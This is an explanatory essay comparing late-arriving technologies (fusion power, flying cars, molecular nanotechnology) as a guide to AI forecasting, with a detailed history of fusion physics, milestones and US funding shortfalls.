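# Fusion power, flying cars and nanotechnology: why technologies that physics allows arrive late, and what this means for forecasting AI

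## The three promises and where they stand in 2026

In the twentieth century, well-informed people expected fusion power, flying cars and molecular nanotechnology within a couple of decades, but almost nobody uses them today. Fusion power means making electricity by joining light atomic nuclei, the reaction that keeps the sun hot. A flying car, in the original sense, drives on roads and also flies. Molecular nanotechnology is the engineer K. Eric Drexler's proposal to build products by placing molecules one by one under programmed control. Advocates of each technology found nothing in known physics that ruled it out, and each was predicted to arrive by a date that has now passed.

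This record is relevant to forecasting AI because arguments that machines will match people at most kinds of thinking often start from a similar premise: human intelligence is a physical process, so physics allows engineers to build an equivalent. Forecasters still need to work out how much knowing that something is possible helps predict when it will arrive.

### From "possible" to "by 1975"

The argument behind these promises is that no law of physics forbids a certain machine, so it can exist, so people will have it by some date. The first step is easy, because a technology counts as feasible in principle if it is consistent with known physical law, whether or not anyone has built it or knows how to. The second step requires much more. Someone has to find a design that works with available materials and tools, and someone has to fund the search for as long as it lasts. The finished product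 then has to beat what people already use, at a price they will accept and under laws that let them use it. Even if a machine meets all these conditions in 2090, a forecast of 1975 is still wrong.

Suppose a forecaster is certain about the physics and gives an 80 percent chance to each of four further claims (a workable design, steady funding, real demand, everything on schedule), judging each on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. The chance that the forecast comes true is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 percent. This is not a real estimate, because the 80s are invented and anyone can lower the result by splitting the claims into more parts. But it shows how a forecaster can be right about the physics, fairly optimistic about the rest, and still more likely than not to miss the date.

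The Indian physicist Homi Bhabha presided over the first United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, held in Geneva in August 1955. In his opening address, he noted that the hydrogen bomb already got its energy from fusion, and he saw nothing in basic science that ruled out a controlled version. He then predicted that a method for controlling fusion would be found "within the next two decades", as quoted by Gateway House, a Mumbai think tank.

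Time's report from the conference helps explain the confidence. Fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei, had gone from the laboratory to a working 5,000-kilowatt Soviet power station in about 12 years, and Britain was planning to draw 40 percent of its electricity from fission reactors by 1975. At that pace, two decades was a generous estimate for fusion, and Bhabha insisted he was being conservative. But his forecast depended on the additional assumption that fusion would develop as quickly as fission had, which turned out to be false. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, knew the same physics and called fusion power a long-range project.

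In an even clearer example from nanotechnology, a statement about what physics allows was later used as evidence that most of the research was done. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman argued in a talk that the principles of physics "do not speak against the possibility of maneuvering things atom by atom". According to Reason's *It's a Small, Small World*, Senator Al Gore cited that talk at a US Senate hearing in 1992 as the best evidence that the research breakthroughs had "long since occurred".

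Drexler, the witness at that hearing, was more careful than his questioner. When the senators asked what progress to expect by 2010, he answered that he knew how to calculate the behavior of molecular machinery but not the rate of progress of a research program.

### What the three names cover

The term "fusion power" has kept its original meaning. The promise was useful electricity, so a machine that fuses nuclei but consumes more power than it returns does not fulfill it. The fuel is usually deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that engineers can extract from seawater. Part of its appeal in 1955 was that a pound cost $140, compared with $11,000 for a pound of pure uranium-235. The gas must be so hot and at such high pressure that no solid vessel can hold it, so most designs confine it with magnetic fields.

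The term "flying car" has changed its meaning at least once, which makes the forecasts hard to score. A November 1924 newspaper report, reprinted in Gizmodo's *Flying Automobile of the Near Future (1924)*, described an owner driving around the city, turning into a pasture, unfolding the wings and taking off for the next town. People also hoped more broadly for a family aircraft of any kind. According to American Heritage, millions of Americans expected that people would come to own airplanes, and later helicopters, as they had cars.

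Companies now use the name "flying car" to sell electric aircraft that take off and land vertically (eVTOLs). In *The Rodney Brooks Rules for Predicting a Technology's Commercial Success* (IEEE Spectrum, November 2018), the roboticist Rodney Brooks noted that these vehicles typically have no road wheels, so passengers need other transport to reach the aircraft and to get home from it. They also avoid the old problem of fitting a good car and a good plane into one body. A successful eVTOL would therefore be a real achievement, but it would not be the flying car people expected in 1924.

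The confusion is worse with nanotechnology, because the word covers two fields and one of them is thriving. Keiper (2003), in *The Nanotechnology Revolution*, blamed scientists and engineers for much of it. *Molecular Manufacturing*, testimony to the US Congress, distinguished industry's use of "nanotechnology" for almost anything much smaller than microtechnology, such as nanoparticles, from the advanced kind, which means broad control over individual atoms. The central device in Drexler's version, which is the advanced kind, is the assembler, a molecular-scale robot arm that takes a molecule from a supply line and forces it into position on the workpiece. Billions of these arms, working in parallel and cycling millions of times a second, would build objects large enough to use. Nanomaterials such as fine powders and coatings don't involve such arms, so their commercial success is not evidence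 that Drexler's forecast came true.

### Five stages, and Brooks's rule

"Feasible" covers too much ground to be useful in comparing these cases, so it helps to break it into five stages:

1. **Allowed by physics.** No known law forbids it.
2. **Shown in a laboratory.** Someone has made the essential effect happen under controlled conditions.
3. **Working prototype.** One machine does the whole job, at whatever cost and with experts standing by.
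4. **Product that pays for itself.** Customers cover the cost of building and running it.
5. **Wide use.** It is an ordinary part of life or industry.

A technology's stage depends on what people promised, though some of its components may be further along. In 1989, IBM researchers spelled the company's name by moving 35 xenon atoms across a surface. This answered skeptics who doubted that anyone could hold an atom in place and move it. The researchers did not show an arm assembling a product, so their work moved one component of Drexler's scheme to the laboratory stage without changing the stage of the whole scheme.

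Brooks, who directed MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory and co-founded the robot maker iRobot, uses these stages to judge how far off a technology is. If physics suggests that it will work but nobody has demonstrated it even in a laboratory, it is a long way off. If it exists only in prototypes, it is still distant. If people have deployed versions at scale and the remaining improvements are evolutionary, it may come fairly soon, though it will go unused if nobody wants it. He argues that people learn whether something possible is also practical only by trying it. By this rule, electric cars are fairly easy because manufacturers had a century of practice with brakes, steering, seats and windshield wipers, and needed to change only part of the car. Brooks put fusion reactors, flying cars and self-driving cars among the very hard cases.

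The last stage can be slow even when no scientific obstacle remains. Brooks gives the example of IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses. Engineers had fully defined it by 1996, and in 2010 the target date for switching to it was 2012, but in 2014, 99 percent of traffic still used the old system.

The rule sorts technologies sensibly, but "distant" does not specify a number of years. Brooks gave an estimate for the early part of the path in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* in August 2026. He wrote that new research ideas take ten to twenty years to reach really solid laboratory demonstrations, and that some take much longer because of false starts or one very hard step. If that is right, the first stage alone could take all of Bhabha's two decades, leaving no time to build power stations.

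Self-driving cars, which have reached limited service, provide a rough check on the rule. In 2018 Brooks placed Waymo's driverless taxis at the demonstration stage. His *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* reports that by 2025 the company had service in five major US cities, with remote staff who can step in, and planned to double that in 2026. In this case "distant" meant about seven years to limited service, while for flying cars it has meant more than a century so far.

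### The dated forecasts

Old predictions tend to be embellished as people repeat them, and the best-known one about flying cars can't be counted as a missed forecast. Henry Ford's "Mark my word. A combination airplane and motor car is coming" is usually dated to 1940, but Popular Science's *Looking back at Henry Ford's Flivver* (2001) says only that Ford was reputed to have said it. The quote also doesn't say when the vehicle would arrive.

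A better one comes from Eddie Rickenbacker, the First World War fighter pilot and car designer, who wrote for the same magazine in July 1924. Popular Science (2013) gives the headline as "Flying Autos in 20 Years", and Popular Science's *Archive Gallery* adds that he expected them to be commonplace by then, which implies 1944.

The American Historical Association's *Will There Be a Plane in Every Garage?* (1945), a pamphlet for American soldiers, was more cautious. It predicted that "at least five or ten years" would pass before flying cars or helicopters found widespread use. That was a minimum, and events have not contradicted it. The pamphlet also described the hybrids of its day as neither very good cars nor very good planes. For ordinary private aircraft, it collected predictions ranging from 20,000 to 450,400 planes within five or ten years of the war's end. The highest prediction was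 more than twenty times the lowest, which suggests that nobody knew much about demand.

Bhabha's fusion forecast is well documented, but accounts of what he predicted differ. Time reported that he predicted useful electric power by 1975. In the speech itself, he predicted only a method for releasing fusion energy in a controlled way, and Scientific American likewise wrote in October 1955 of deriving energy from controlled fusion within 20 years. This weaker forecast also failed if the method had to yield more energy than it used. The first laboratory shot in which fusion fuel released more energy than the machine delivered to it came in December 2022, at the National Ignition Facility in California, 67 years after the speech.

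Temming's *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn't delivered clean energy* reprints a Science News item from February 1968 in which the physicist David J. Rose was more cautious. He thought full-scale development could begin within five years and fusion might need another 20 to 30 years to reach the grid. Adding the two gives 1993 to 2003. Rose had thirteen more years of evidence than Bhabha and allowed for separate stages, but his estimate was still decades too early.

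Drexler's dates need the most care because he gave several and meant different things by them. At the 1992 hearing he told Gore that 15 years "would not be surprising for major, large-scale applications", which points to 2007 but is not a firm promise. In Wired in 1993, according to a record at Elon University, he extended the trend in miniaturization to devices of molecular size around 2015. That forecast was about shrinking components, not about assemblers.

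In 1994, according to the Foresight Institute's *Changing the world with a nanofabricator that could make anything*, Drexler advised people counting on the benefits to plan on 20 years, and people worried about a competitor getting there first to plan on 10. Both figures were safety margins rather than best guesses. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded to promote his vision, conceded in 2018 that there was no sign that anyone was close to building a nanofabricator. It also asked whether the technology always appears to be about 20 years away. The futurist Ray Kurzweil's date for the debut of advanced nanotechnology, 2025, has since passed.

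The table takes one early forecast for each technology and sets it against the present.

| Technology | Early forecast | Who and when | Date implied | Stage reached by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion power | Controlled fusion energy "within the next two decades" | Homi Bhabha, August 1955; contemporary report in Time | 1975 | Shown in a laboratory; no fusion plant supplies a grid |
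| Flying cars | "Flying Autos in 20 Years" | Eddie Rickenbacker, July 1924, in Popular Science | 1944 | Working prototype, both for cars with wings and for eVTOLs |
| Molecular nanotechnology | 15 years "would not be surprising" for large-scale applications | K. Eric Drexler, June 1992, Senate testimony recounted in Reason | 2007 | Allowed by physics, though critics dispute whether the full scheme could work; laboratories have shown single steps only |

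Flying cars reached something like the prototype stage before Rickenbacker made his forecast, and then stayed there. Glenn Curtiss's Autoplane managed a few hops in 1917, and inventors produced new models in every decade that followed. Brooks wrote in mid-2026 that no eVTOL was in commercial service. The head of one company had told him of six sales of a single-seater to wealthy individuals, at four million dollars each. Brooks does not expect flying cars to make up even 0.01 percent of US cars before 2042.

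The three technologies are stuck at different stages, probably for different reasons. Fusion may be late because the physics was harder than theory predicted, or because governments never paid to build the machine. Regulators may have kept flying cars on the ground, or the vehicles may have performed poorly. People still dispute whether anyone has shown that the full nanotechnology scheme is possible, and whether anyone has seriously tried to build it. If fusion is late mainly for lack of money, its delay is a weak guide to AI, which has plenty. If it is late because the theory left out the hard part, the delay should worry AI forecasters more.

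It is also unclear whether AI belongs with fusion, flying cars and nanotechnology. Brooks (2017) thought human-like general AI was "of course" possible in principle but much further off than most pundits supposed. A sensible person might have said the same about fusion in 1955. Part of Brooks's evidence was that no program could understand a page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming class. AI models have since far surpassed that student. This does not tell us when general AI will arrive, but flying cars never made that kind of progress in a hundred years of prototypes.

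## Fusion: the view that the physics was harder than the theory

When Homi Bhabha made his two-decade forecast in 1955, physicists understood the fusion reaction but not how to keep the fuel hot. One explanation for fusion's lateness is that keeping the fuel hot was nearly all of the difficulty, and forecasters gave dates before anyone had a theory of it.

The fuel in a fusion machine is a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have separated into nuclei and electrons. When the astrophysicist Lyman Spitzer started Princeton's fusion project in 1951, physicists knew almost nothing about plasmas and had no theory of magnetic confinement, according to *Martin David Kruskal* (2017), a memoir of the project's first employee. *Physical Origin of H-Mode* (2024) recounts that the hydrogen bomb had led people to expect a fusion reactor within a decade. Fission was a misleading guide too. Uranium fuel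 stays solid in its rods while neutrons carry the chain reaction from nucleus to nucleus, so the builders of the first reactors never had to confine anything at 100 million degrees.

### The condition for ignition

The easiest fuel to burn is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen. When their nuclei fuse, they produce a neutron with 14.1 MeV of energy and a helium nucleus, or alpha particle, with 3.5 MeV (an MeV is a million electronvolts, a unit for the energy of single particles). The neutron has no electric charge, so it flies through the magnetic field and into the wall. The field traps the charged alpha particle, which heats the fuel by colliding with it. At ignition, alpha heating alone replaces the heat the fuel loses, so the operators can switch off the external heaters.

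John Lawson, an engineer at Britain's Harwell laboratory, worked out the basic energy balance in a secret report in 1955. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, extended it to include heat leaking out of the plasma. Take a cubic meter of plasma with n fuel nuclei, half deuterium and half tritium, at temperature T:

- Alpha particles add heat at the rate n²⟨σv⟩E/4. E is the 3.5 MeV that each alpha particle carries, and ⟨σv⟩, the reactivity, measures how readily the nuclei fuse at that temperature. The n²/4 comes from multiplying the n/2 deuterium nuclei by the n/2 tritium nuclei.
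- Electrons lose energy as X-rays when they swerve past nuclei. This loss is Cn²√T, where C is a known constant.
- Heat leaks out at the rate 3nT/τ. The plasma stores 3nT of heat, and τ, the energy confinement time, is how long that amount takes to escape.

At ignition the gain equals the losses:

n²⟨σv⟩E/4 = Cn²√T + 3nT/τ

Dividing by n, solving for nτ and multiplying by T gives the triple product, the standard measure of progress toward fusion:

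nTτ = 3T² / (⟨σv⟩E/4 − C√T)

The right-hand side depends only on temperature. Wurzel and Hsu found that its minimum is 2.9 × 10²¹ keV s per cubic meter, at 14 keV. (Plasma physicists give temperatures as energies. One keV is about 11.6 million degrees, so 14 keV is about 160 million.) Below 4.3 keV, the X-rays carry off more energy than the alpha particles supply, and no amount of insulation will produce ignition. At 14 keV, the X-rays take only about 6 percent of the alpha heating, so ignition depends almost entirely on how fast heat leaks out.

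High temperature requires powerful heaters and very clean fuel, because impurities radiate heat away. High density requires strong magnets. A plasma with 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic meter has about 250,000 times fewer particles than the same volume of air, but at 14 keV its pressure is more than four atmospheres, which the magnetic field has to balance. At that density and temperature, ignition needs an energy confinement time of about two seconds. Confinement time measures how well the plasma is insulated, so a machine can run for minutes even if its fuel would cool in a tenth of a second without the heaters.

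Designers can trade density against confinement time. In laser fusion, the fuel is about a hundred billion times denser than in the example above and stays together for less than a ten-billionth of a second. Designers cannot trade away temperature in the same way, because nuclei fuse at a useful rate only within a limited range of temperatures.

Lawson did not address how a machine would confine the plasma, and he assumed that no heat leaked out by conduction. This was a sensible way to find a reactor's minimum requirements, but physicists still had no reliable theory of how well a real machine would confine the plasma.

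### Instabilities and turbulence

Many early machines were pinches, which pass a large current through the gas so that the current's own magnetic field squeezes and heats it. A perfectly straight column of plasma would stay in place, but a slight bend crowds the magnetic field on the inside of the curve, and the stronger field there pushes the bend further out. A slight narrowing also grows, because the field is strongest where the column is thinnest. These instabilities, called the kink and the sausage, broke up the plasma within millionths of a second. According to *The Study of a Fibre Z-Pinch*, physicists then developed a stability theory, which showed that no cylindrical arrangement could eliminate such instabilities.

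Even a plasma that stayed in place lost heat much too fast. In the classical theory, a charged particle spirals around a magnetic field line and moves to a neighboring line only when it collides. Losses should then fall with the square of the field, so doubling it should cut them to a quarter. In experiments, losses instead followed a rule that the physicist David Bohm had proposed in the 1940s, under which doubling the field only halves them.

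If Bohm's rule had held for every machine, magnetic fusion would have been close to hopeless. Suppose a ring of plasma measures 2 meters from its center line to its edge, has a temperature of 14 keV, and sits in a field of 5 tesla, about 100,000 times the Earth's. The rule gives a confinement time of roughly 4 milliseconds. At the density used above, ignition needs about 2 seconds, or 500 times as long.

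The extra losses come mostly from turbulence, in which small eddies carry heat from the hot center to the cooler edge. *Physical Origin of H-Mode* describes about 30 years of struggle with this "anomalous transport". Then, in 1982, operators of the German machine ASDEX found a state, now called H-mode, in which the edge of the plasma suddenly insulates much better.

Losses in modern machines usually follow a milder rule, called gyro-Bohm, which describes eddies about as wide as a particle's spiral path. *Required toroidal confinement for fusion and omnigeneity* (2022) calculates that a plasma at 10 keV can keep itself burning with losses at roughly that level, but that above 35 keV it would need insulation ten times better. Designers in the 1950s could not have known either figure.

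At least one physicist saw trouble coming. In 1952 Spitzer predicted difficulties for machines that rely on a large plasma current, according to *Adjoint methods for stellarator shape optimization and sensitivity analysis* (2020). His own design, the stellarator, avoided that current by using twisted external coils, but the twisted shape let particles drift out. *Magnetic Field Line Chaos, Cantori, and Turnstiles in Toroidal Plasmas* (2025) reports that by 1980 physicists thought these losses ruled out a stellarator power plant. New mathematics that year let designers search for shapes with much lower losses. So even a physicist who foresaw one obstacle could run into another that took almost thirty years to get around.

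### ZETA's neutrons

Britain's ZETA was the world's largest fusion machine when it started up at Harwell in August 1957. It was a ring-shaped pinch with extra magnets to stiffen the plasma, and it seemed to work. The plasma lasted thousandths of a second rather than millionths. On August 30, with deuterium in the machine, the team detected about a million neutrons per pulse. Light from impurities suggested a temperature of 1 to 5 million degrees, and fusion at that temperature should have produced that many neutrons, to within a factor of two.

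At a press conference in late January 1958, Harwell's director, John Cockcroft, said under questioning that he was "90 percent certain" the neutrons came from fusion, according to ITER's *Sixty years ago*. The next morning's Daily Sketch announced "A Sun of our own!" Hendry and Lawson's *Fusion research in the UK 1945–1960* (1993) subtitled its chapter on ZETA's first results "Neutrons and 'Wild Surmise'".

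Spitzer had visited the machine and calculated that it could not have heated the plasma that much in so short a pulse. Within months Harwell withdrew the claim. Its new director, Basil Schonland, announced that the neutrons had not come from uniformly hot fuel. Time reported that fast atoms had apparently been striking slow ones. The instabilities that were ruining the confinement had also created strong electric fields, which accelerated particles and so produced the neutrons that had been mistaken for a sign of success.

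Later data show that ZETA was far from ignition. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) lists its temperature as 0.09 keV, its confinement time as a ten-thousandth of a second and its triple product as 9.0 × 10¹⁴. Ignition requires a triple product about three million times as large.

ZETA is strong evidence for the view that theory had left out the hard part. Even experienced physicists with direct access to the machine could not tell whether fusion was happening inside it. A forecaster who relied on their judgment in January 1958 would have predicted fusion power much too early.

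### The tokamak and the rise of the triple product

Progress was poor for the next decade. Princeton's largest stellarator, the Model C, reached a triple product of 1.0 × 10¹⁴ in 1969, about a ninth of what ZETA had reached twelve years earlier.

The breakthrough came from Moscow, where physicists had built the tokamak. In this machine, coils around a ring-shaped chamber create a magnetic field along the ring, and a current through the plasma creates another field around it. The combined field winds around the ring like the stripes on a barber's pole. In 1968 the Soviet team reported that its T-3 tokamak held heat far better than other machines. ZETA had given Western physicists reason to doubt temperature readings, so in 1969 a British team that included Derek Robinson took its own equipment to Moscow. The team measured the temperature by scattering laser light off the plasma's electrons,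 a technique developed on ZETA, and confirmed the Soviet result.

T-3's electrons reached about 12 million degrees, and its plasma held heat for 3 milliseconds. Its triple product was 2.0 × 10¹⁶, about 22 times ZETA's. Dean (2002), in *Fifty years of U.S. fusion research*, called what followed an "international stampede". Most of the field moved to tokamaks, and research on other designs fell behind, according to *Simulations of poloidal flow stabilization of ballooning modes* (2024).

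In Wurzel and Hsu's tables, the record then rises steeply. Princeton's PLT tokamak reached 3.2 × 10¹⁸ in 1976, MIT's Alcator C reached 1.2 × 10²⁰ in 1984, and Princeton's Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) reached 7.9 × 10²⁰ in 1995. The TFTR plasma was about 140 times hotter than T-3's, held its heat about 90 times longer and was three times denser. Together, these gains multiply to a factor of nearly 40,000 in 26 years, a doubling about every 20 months.

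The triple product makes TFTR look slightly closer to breakeven than it was. In principle, a plasma at 14 keV needs a triple product of only 4.6 × 10²⁰ to reach scientific breakeven, where fusion releases as much energy as the machine delivers to the fuel. TFTR's record was well above that, but the same shot produced fusion power equal to only 16 percent of its heating power. At 43 keV, its fuel was far hotter than the ideal, which raised the triple product without a matching increase in the fusion rate. The 4.6 × 10²⁰ figure is also calculated for pure fuel at an even temperature, while the tables give peak values at the center of a real plasma.

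The better measure near breakeven is scientific gain, or Q, the fusion energy released divided by the energy delivered to the fuel. TFTR's highest Q was about 0.28. On October 31, 1997, the Joint European Torus (JET), in England, produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from about 26 megawatts of heating. Windridge (2018), in *Nuclear fusion*, and Wurzel and Hsu (2021) both gave JET's gain as 0.64, while Wurzel and Hsu's 2025 tables list 0.62 and 0.63 for two shots that day.

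No tokamak has beaten either record since. JET produced more total energy in later runs, 59 megajoules in 2021 and 69 in 2023, but its operators were aiming for long pulses, and the gain was below 0.4. Researchers had expected more progress. Windridge recalls that in 1988 two senior researchers in Britain thought the next generation of experiments should be able to demonstrate ignition.

### The National Ignition Facility and two kinds of gain

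Laser fusion reached breakeven first, with a December 2022 shot at the National Ignition Facility (NIF), part of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The machine fires 192 laser beams into a small metal cylinder. The inside of the cylinder gives off X-rays, which blast away the surface of a fuel capsule about a millimeter across, and the recoil crushes the fuel.

Theory also fell short at the National Ignition Facility (NIF), which began operating in 2009 and whose first experiments were far from breakeven. *National Ignition Facility Achieves Long-Sought Fusion Goal* (Thomas, 2022) reports that a 2015 government review found it unclear whether the machine could reach ignition at all. The team reached ignition in 2022 after raising the laser energy, adjusting the firing of the beams and improving the target.

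Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) attributes the best shot since then, on April 7, 2025, to a higher-quality target and better laser delivery. Its yield of 8.6 megajoules was still the record in late November 2026, according to *Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT. The same report describes a new capsule in which the amount of tungsten rises and falls gradually through the shell instead of forming a layer with sharp edges, which encourage instabilities that mix shell material into the fuel. Shots with the new capsule produced up to 2.2 times as many neutrons as the closest comparable shot with the old one.

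NIF has no generator, so the last two rows of the table are for a hypothetical power station with the same performance. They assume that the station turns 40 percent of all the heat, from the fusion and the laser together, into electricity.

| | December 2022 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity drawn by the laser | about 300 MJ | about 300 MJ |
| Laser energy delivered to the target | 2.05 MJ | 2.08 MJ |
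| Fusion energy released | 3.15 MJ | 8.6 MJ |
| Scientific gain | 1.5 | 4.1 |
| Electricity a plant could generate | 2.1 MJ | 4.3 MJ |
| Plant gain | 0.007 | 0.014 |

Plant gain is the electricity a fusion plant would send out divided by the electricity it draws. A station built around NIF's best shot would return about one and a half percent of the electricity it used. It is still accurate to say that the shot produced four times the energy put in, because that figure counts only the laser energy delivered to the target.

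The gap comes mainly from the laser, which turns less than 1 percent of its electricity into light on the target. More energy is lost between the target and the fuel. About 250 kilojoules reach the capsule, according to Physics Today's *National Ignition Facility earns its name for a second time*, and *Quantum effects in plasmas* (2026) estimates that about 20 kilojoules reach the fuel. Measured against those 20 kilojoules, the record shot had a gain of more than 400, so a claim about fusion gain is hard to interpret without knowing which energy the output was divided by.

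Plant gain equals the efficiency of turning heat into electricity, times the efficiency of the laser or heaters, times Q + 1. With NIF's laser, a plant would need a Q of about 360 just to power itself. Wurzel and Hsu estimate that a practical laser plant needs a Q of at least 100, assuming a laser that is 10 percent efficient. A magnetic plant, whose heaters should be more than 50 percent efficient, needs a Q of about 20. Either would give a plant gain of around 4. Tokamaks therefore need a lower Q, but the highest any has reached is still below 1, while NIF has exceeded a Q of 4 with a laser unsuited to a power plant.

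NIF's main purpose is to help the US government check its nuclear weapons without test explosions, and it was not designed to produce power. A laser power station would have to fire several times a second, and in 2022 Livermore's director, Kim Budil, was still asking whether the laboratory could do it more than once a day. Livermore has since lowered the laser's maximum energy from 2.2 to 1.9 megajoules while it refurbishes worn optics. Budil estimated that a few decades of research could put the laboratory in a position to build a power plant.

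### What a power plant still needs

A machine with enough gain would still not be a power station. The first difficulty is the supply of tritium fuel. Tritium has a half-life of about 12 years, so almost none exists in nature. A plant producing a gigawatt of fusion power around the clock would burn about 56 kilograms of it a year and would have to make its own. Designers plan to surround the plasma with a blanket containing lithium, because a neutron that strikes lithium-6 produces a tritium nucleus and heat. But each fusion reaction uses up one tritium nucleus and releases only one neutron, and some neutrons will miss the lithium. Designers therefore add beryllium or lead, which can release two neutrons when one strikes them. No fusion machine has yet bred its own tritium.

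The neutrons also damage the machine. They carry four fifths of the fusion energy, and each has about seven times the energy of a typical fission neutron. Inside a steel wall, they knock atoms out of position and create helium, so the metal swells and becomes brittle. They also make it radioactive. Engineers need materials that last for years under this bombardment, but no existing machine can reproduce the full dose for testing. Experiments that run for a few seconds at a time have revealed little about this damage.

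The remaining fifth of the energy heats the plasma and then has to leave it. In a tokamak producing 2 gigawatts of fusion power, that is 400 megawatts, and the magnetic field guides much of it onto narrow strips of wall. Spreading out this heat without cooling the center of the plasma is a separate research problem.

Tokamaks can also fail suddenly. The current that runs through the plasma and helps confine it can cause instabilities that end the run in a disruption, in which the plasma dumps its heat and current into the surrounding structure within milliseconds. An experiment can tolerate some disruptions, but a power station could tolerate very few. Stellarators largely avoid the problem because they don't need a large current in the plasma, which is one reason interest in them has revived.

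Wurzel and Hsu treat energy gain as only one of three equally important kinds of progress, along with economics and social acceptance. They note that most private fusion companies have chosen designs with lower demonstrated performance than tokamaks because they expect those designs to make cheaper or more acceptable power plants. If the companies are right, some of the progress since the T-3 tokamak went into improving a design that is less suited to power plants than the alternatives.

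### Difficulty does not fix a date

The difficulty of the physics explains very well why the 1955 forecast failed and why, in the decade after ZETA, researchers had machines but could not make them work. It is a much less convincing explanation for the years after 1995.

By then, researchers had covered most of the distance to ignition. ZETA's triple product had been about three million times too low, while TFTR's was less than four times too low. The real gap was wider because TFTR ran too hot, but even ITER, the large international tokamak now under construction in France, is projected to reach only about nine times TFTR's record at full performance. At the pace of the previous quarter century, researchers would have made that ninefold gain in five or six years, but Wurzel and Hsu's tables now list ITER's result for 2039.

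A defender of the physics explanation can reply that progress was never guaranteed to continue at the same pace. Larger plasmas hold their heat longer, so each advance tended to require a bigger machine than the last, and the engineering problems would have remained even if the trend had continued. This is a good reply, but it changes the explanation from a lack of knowledge to cost. After 1995, physicists had a design for the next machine, but it was very expensive.

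A US Energy Department task force drew a similar distinction in 1999. According to Dean, it concluded that the central scientific question, whether anyone could sustain and control a reaction with enough gain for a commercial plant, "can and will be solved". It did not give a date, writing that the timing would depend on the creativity of scientists and engineers, on management, on international cooperation and on "the adequacy of funding".

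## Fusion: the view that the money was never spent

Funding was only one item on the 1999 task force's list, but there is a good case that it explains most of the delay. In 1976 US officials estimated, for several levels of spending, when a fusion plant could be running. The government then spent far less than required by any schedule that gave a date. On this view, the officials' main target of 1998 was not a failed forecast, because it depended on funding that the government didn't provide.

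The argument applies to the dates that American planners gave in the 1970s, once they had the tokamak to plan around, but not to Homi Bhabha's 1955 forecast, which came with no budget.

### Five budgets and five dates

The schedules come from *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976), by the U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration, which ran federal energy research at the time. The physicist Stephen Dean, who managed the agency's confinement experiments, chaired the planning committee.

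The committee thought the pace would depend partly on results in physics and engineering, and partly on politics: how badly the country needed fusion, how high a priority it gave the program and how much it paid. The political questions were "finally decided by others", so the committee could not give a single date and instead drew up five plans, which it called Logics.

| Plan | Pace | Demonstration plant | Total cost from 1978, in 1978 dollars |
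|---|---|---|---|
| Logic I | Research at an arbitrary level | Possibly never | No total given |
| Logic II | Moderate growth, one project after another | 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| Logic III | Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| Logic IV | Accelerated | 1993 | $14.8 billion |
| Logic V | Maximum effective effort | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

The plan is usually summarized as about $15 billion for a plant between 1993 and 2005, which covers Logics II to IV. Consumer prices have risen about fivefold since 1978, so the bill would be roughly $75 billion today. The committee warned that at the Logic I pace, a practical system "might never be built".

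Going slowly would not have saved money. Logic II had smaller yearly budgets than Logic IV but a total cost about $1.5 billion higher, because laboratory salaries and running costs would have continued for twelve more years. Logic V was expensive because it meant building many machines at once, before anyone knew which designs would work.

Logic III was the reference case. TFTR, the Princeton tokamak, would start up in 1981. Engineers would begin an ignition machine in 1979 and finish it in 1985. An engineering test reactor would follow in 1988, an experimental reactor with net electricity output in 1991, and the demonstration plant in 1998.

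Even full funding did not guarantee that date. In 1979 the program's managers were to grade the tokamak's physics and engineering as good, fair or poor. Depending on the grades, the plant could arrive as early as 1995 or as late as 2005. Poor grades would lead only to a reassessment in 1982, with no date for a plant.

### What the government spent

At first the planners had political support. Dean (2004), in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*, describes the 1970s as a golden age, when budgets grew quickly and construction of TFTR began. On October 7, 1980, President Jimmy Carter signed the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act, which wrote the plan's goal into law as a 20-year, $20 billion effort to build a demonstration plant around the end of the century. But Congress votes on spending every year, so the Act could not bind later budgets. Three months after Carter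 signed it, Ronald Reagan took office and declared the energy crisis over, and the government never carried out the Act.

The table compares the yearly budgets in Logic III with what the magnetic fusion program received. Dean gives the actual budgets in each year's dollars, and the fourth column adjusts them for inflation using US consumer prices.

| Fiscal year | Logic III budget (1978 dollars) | Actual budget (dollars of the day) | Actual budget (1978 dollars) | Share of plan |
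|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | $746 million | $318 million | $159 million | 21% |
| 1995 | $1,041 million | $365 million | $156 million | 15% |
| 1996 | $852 million | $244 million | $101 million | 12% |
| 1997 | $703 million | $225 million | $91 million | 13% |

A broader price index would raise these shares by two or three percentage points, which hardly matters when the gap is this large. The program's funding also fell far short of what the cheaper schedules required. Logic II, the slowest plan with a target date, required $600 million in 1995, nearly four times what the program got.

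In 1990 a government panel led by H. Guyford Stever, a former presidential science adviser, recommended a later date, 2025, for a demonstration plant. It also recommended building a compact tokamak designed to reach ignition and raising the budget to $620 million by 1996. Congress provided less than 40 percent of that amount in 1996, and nobody built the tokamak. Dean thought in 2004 that the tokamak, if built, would probably have reached ignition by then. He may be right, but he had chaired the 1976 committee and spent much of his career arguing for fusion.

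The deepest cuts came when ITER stalled. The United States had joined Europe, Japan and Russia in designing the machine, but through the 1990s the partners did not start construction, mostly for financial reasons. Congress lost patience and cut the US fusion budget by 38 percent between 1995 and 1997. It also told the Energy Department to stop working to a schedule and concentrate on the underlying science. The department closed TFTR in 1997 and left ITER in 1998, both on orders from Congress. The United States rejoined ITER in January 2003, but it never built any of the four large machines that were supposed to follow TFTR.

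Officials also moved fusion from the energy account in the federal budget to the science account. In 1999 Michael Holland, who examined the fusion budget for the White House, said that his office saw fusion as "a science program and not an energy technology program". This view is close to the 1976 committee's Logic I, in which the government supports research at an arbitrary level to develop basic understanding. Logic I was the only path that the planners said might never lead to a power plant.

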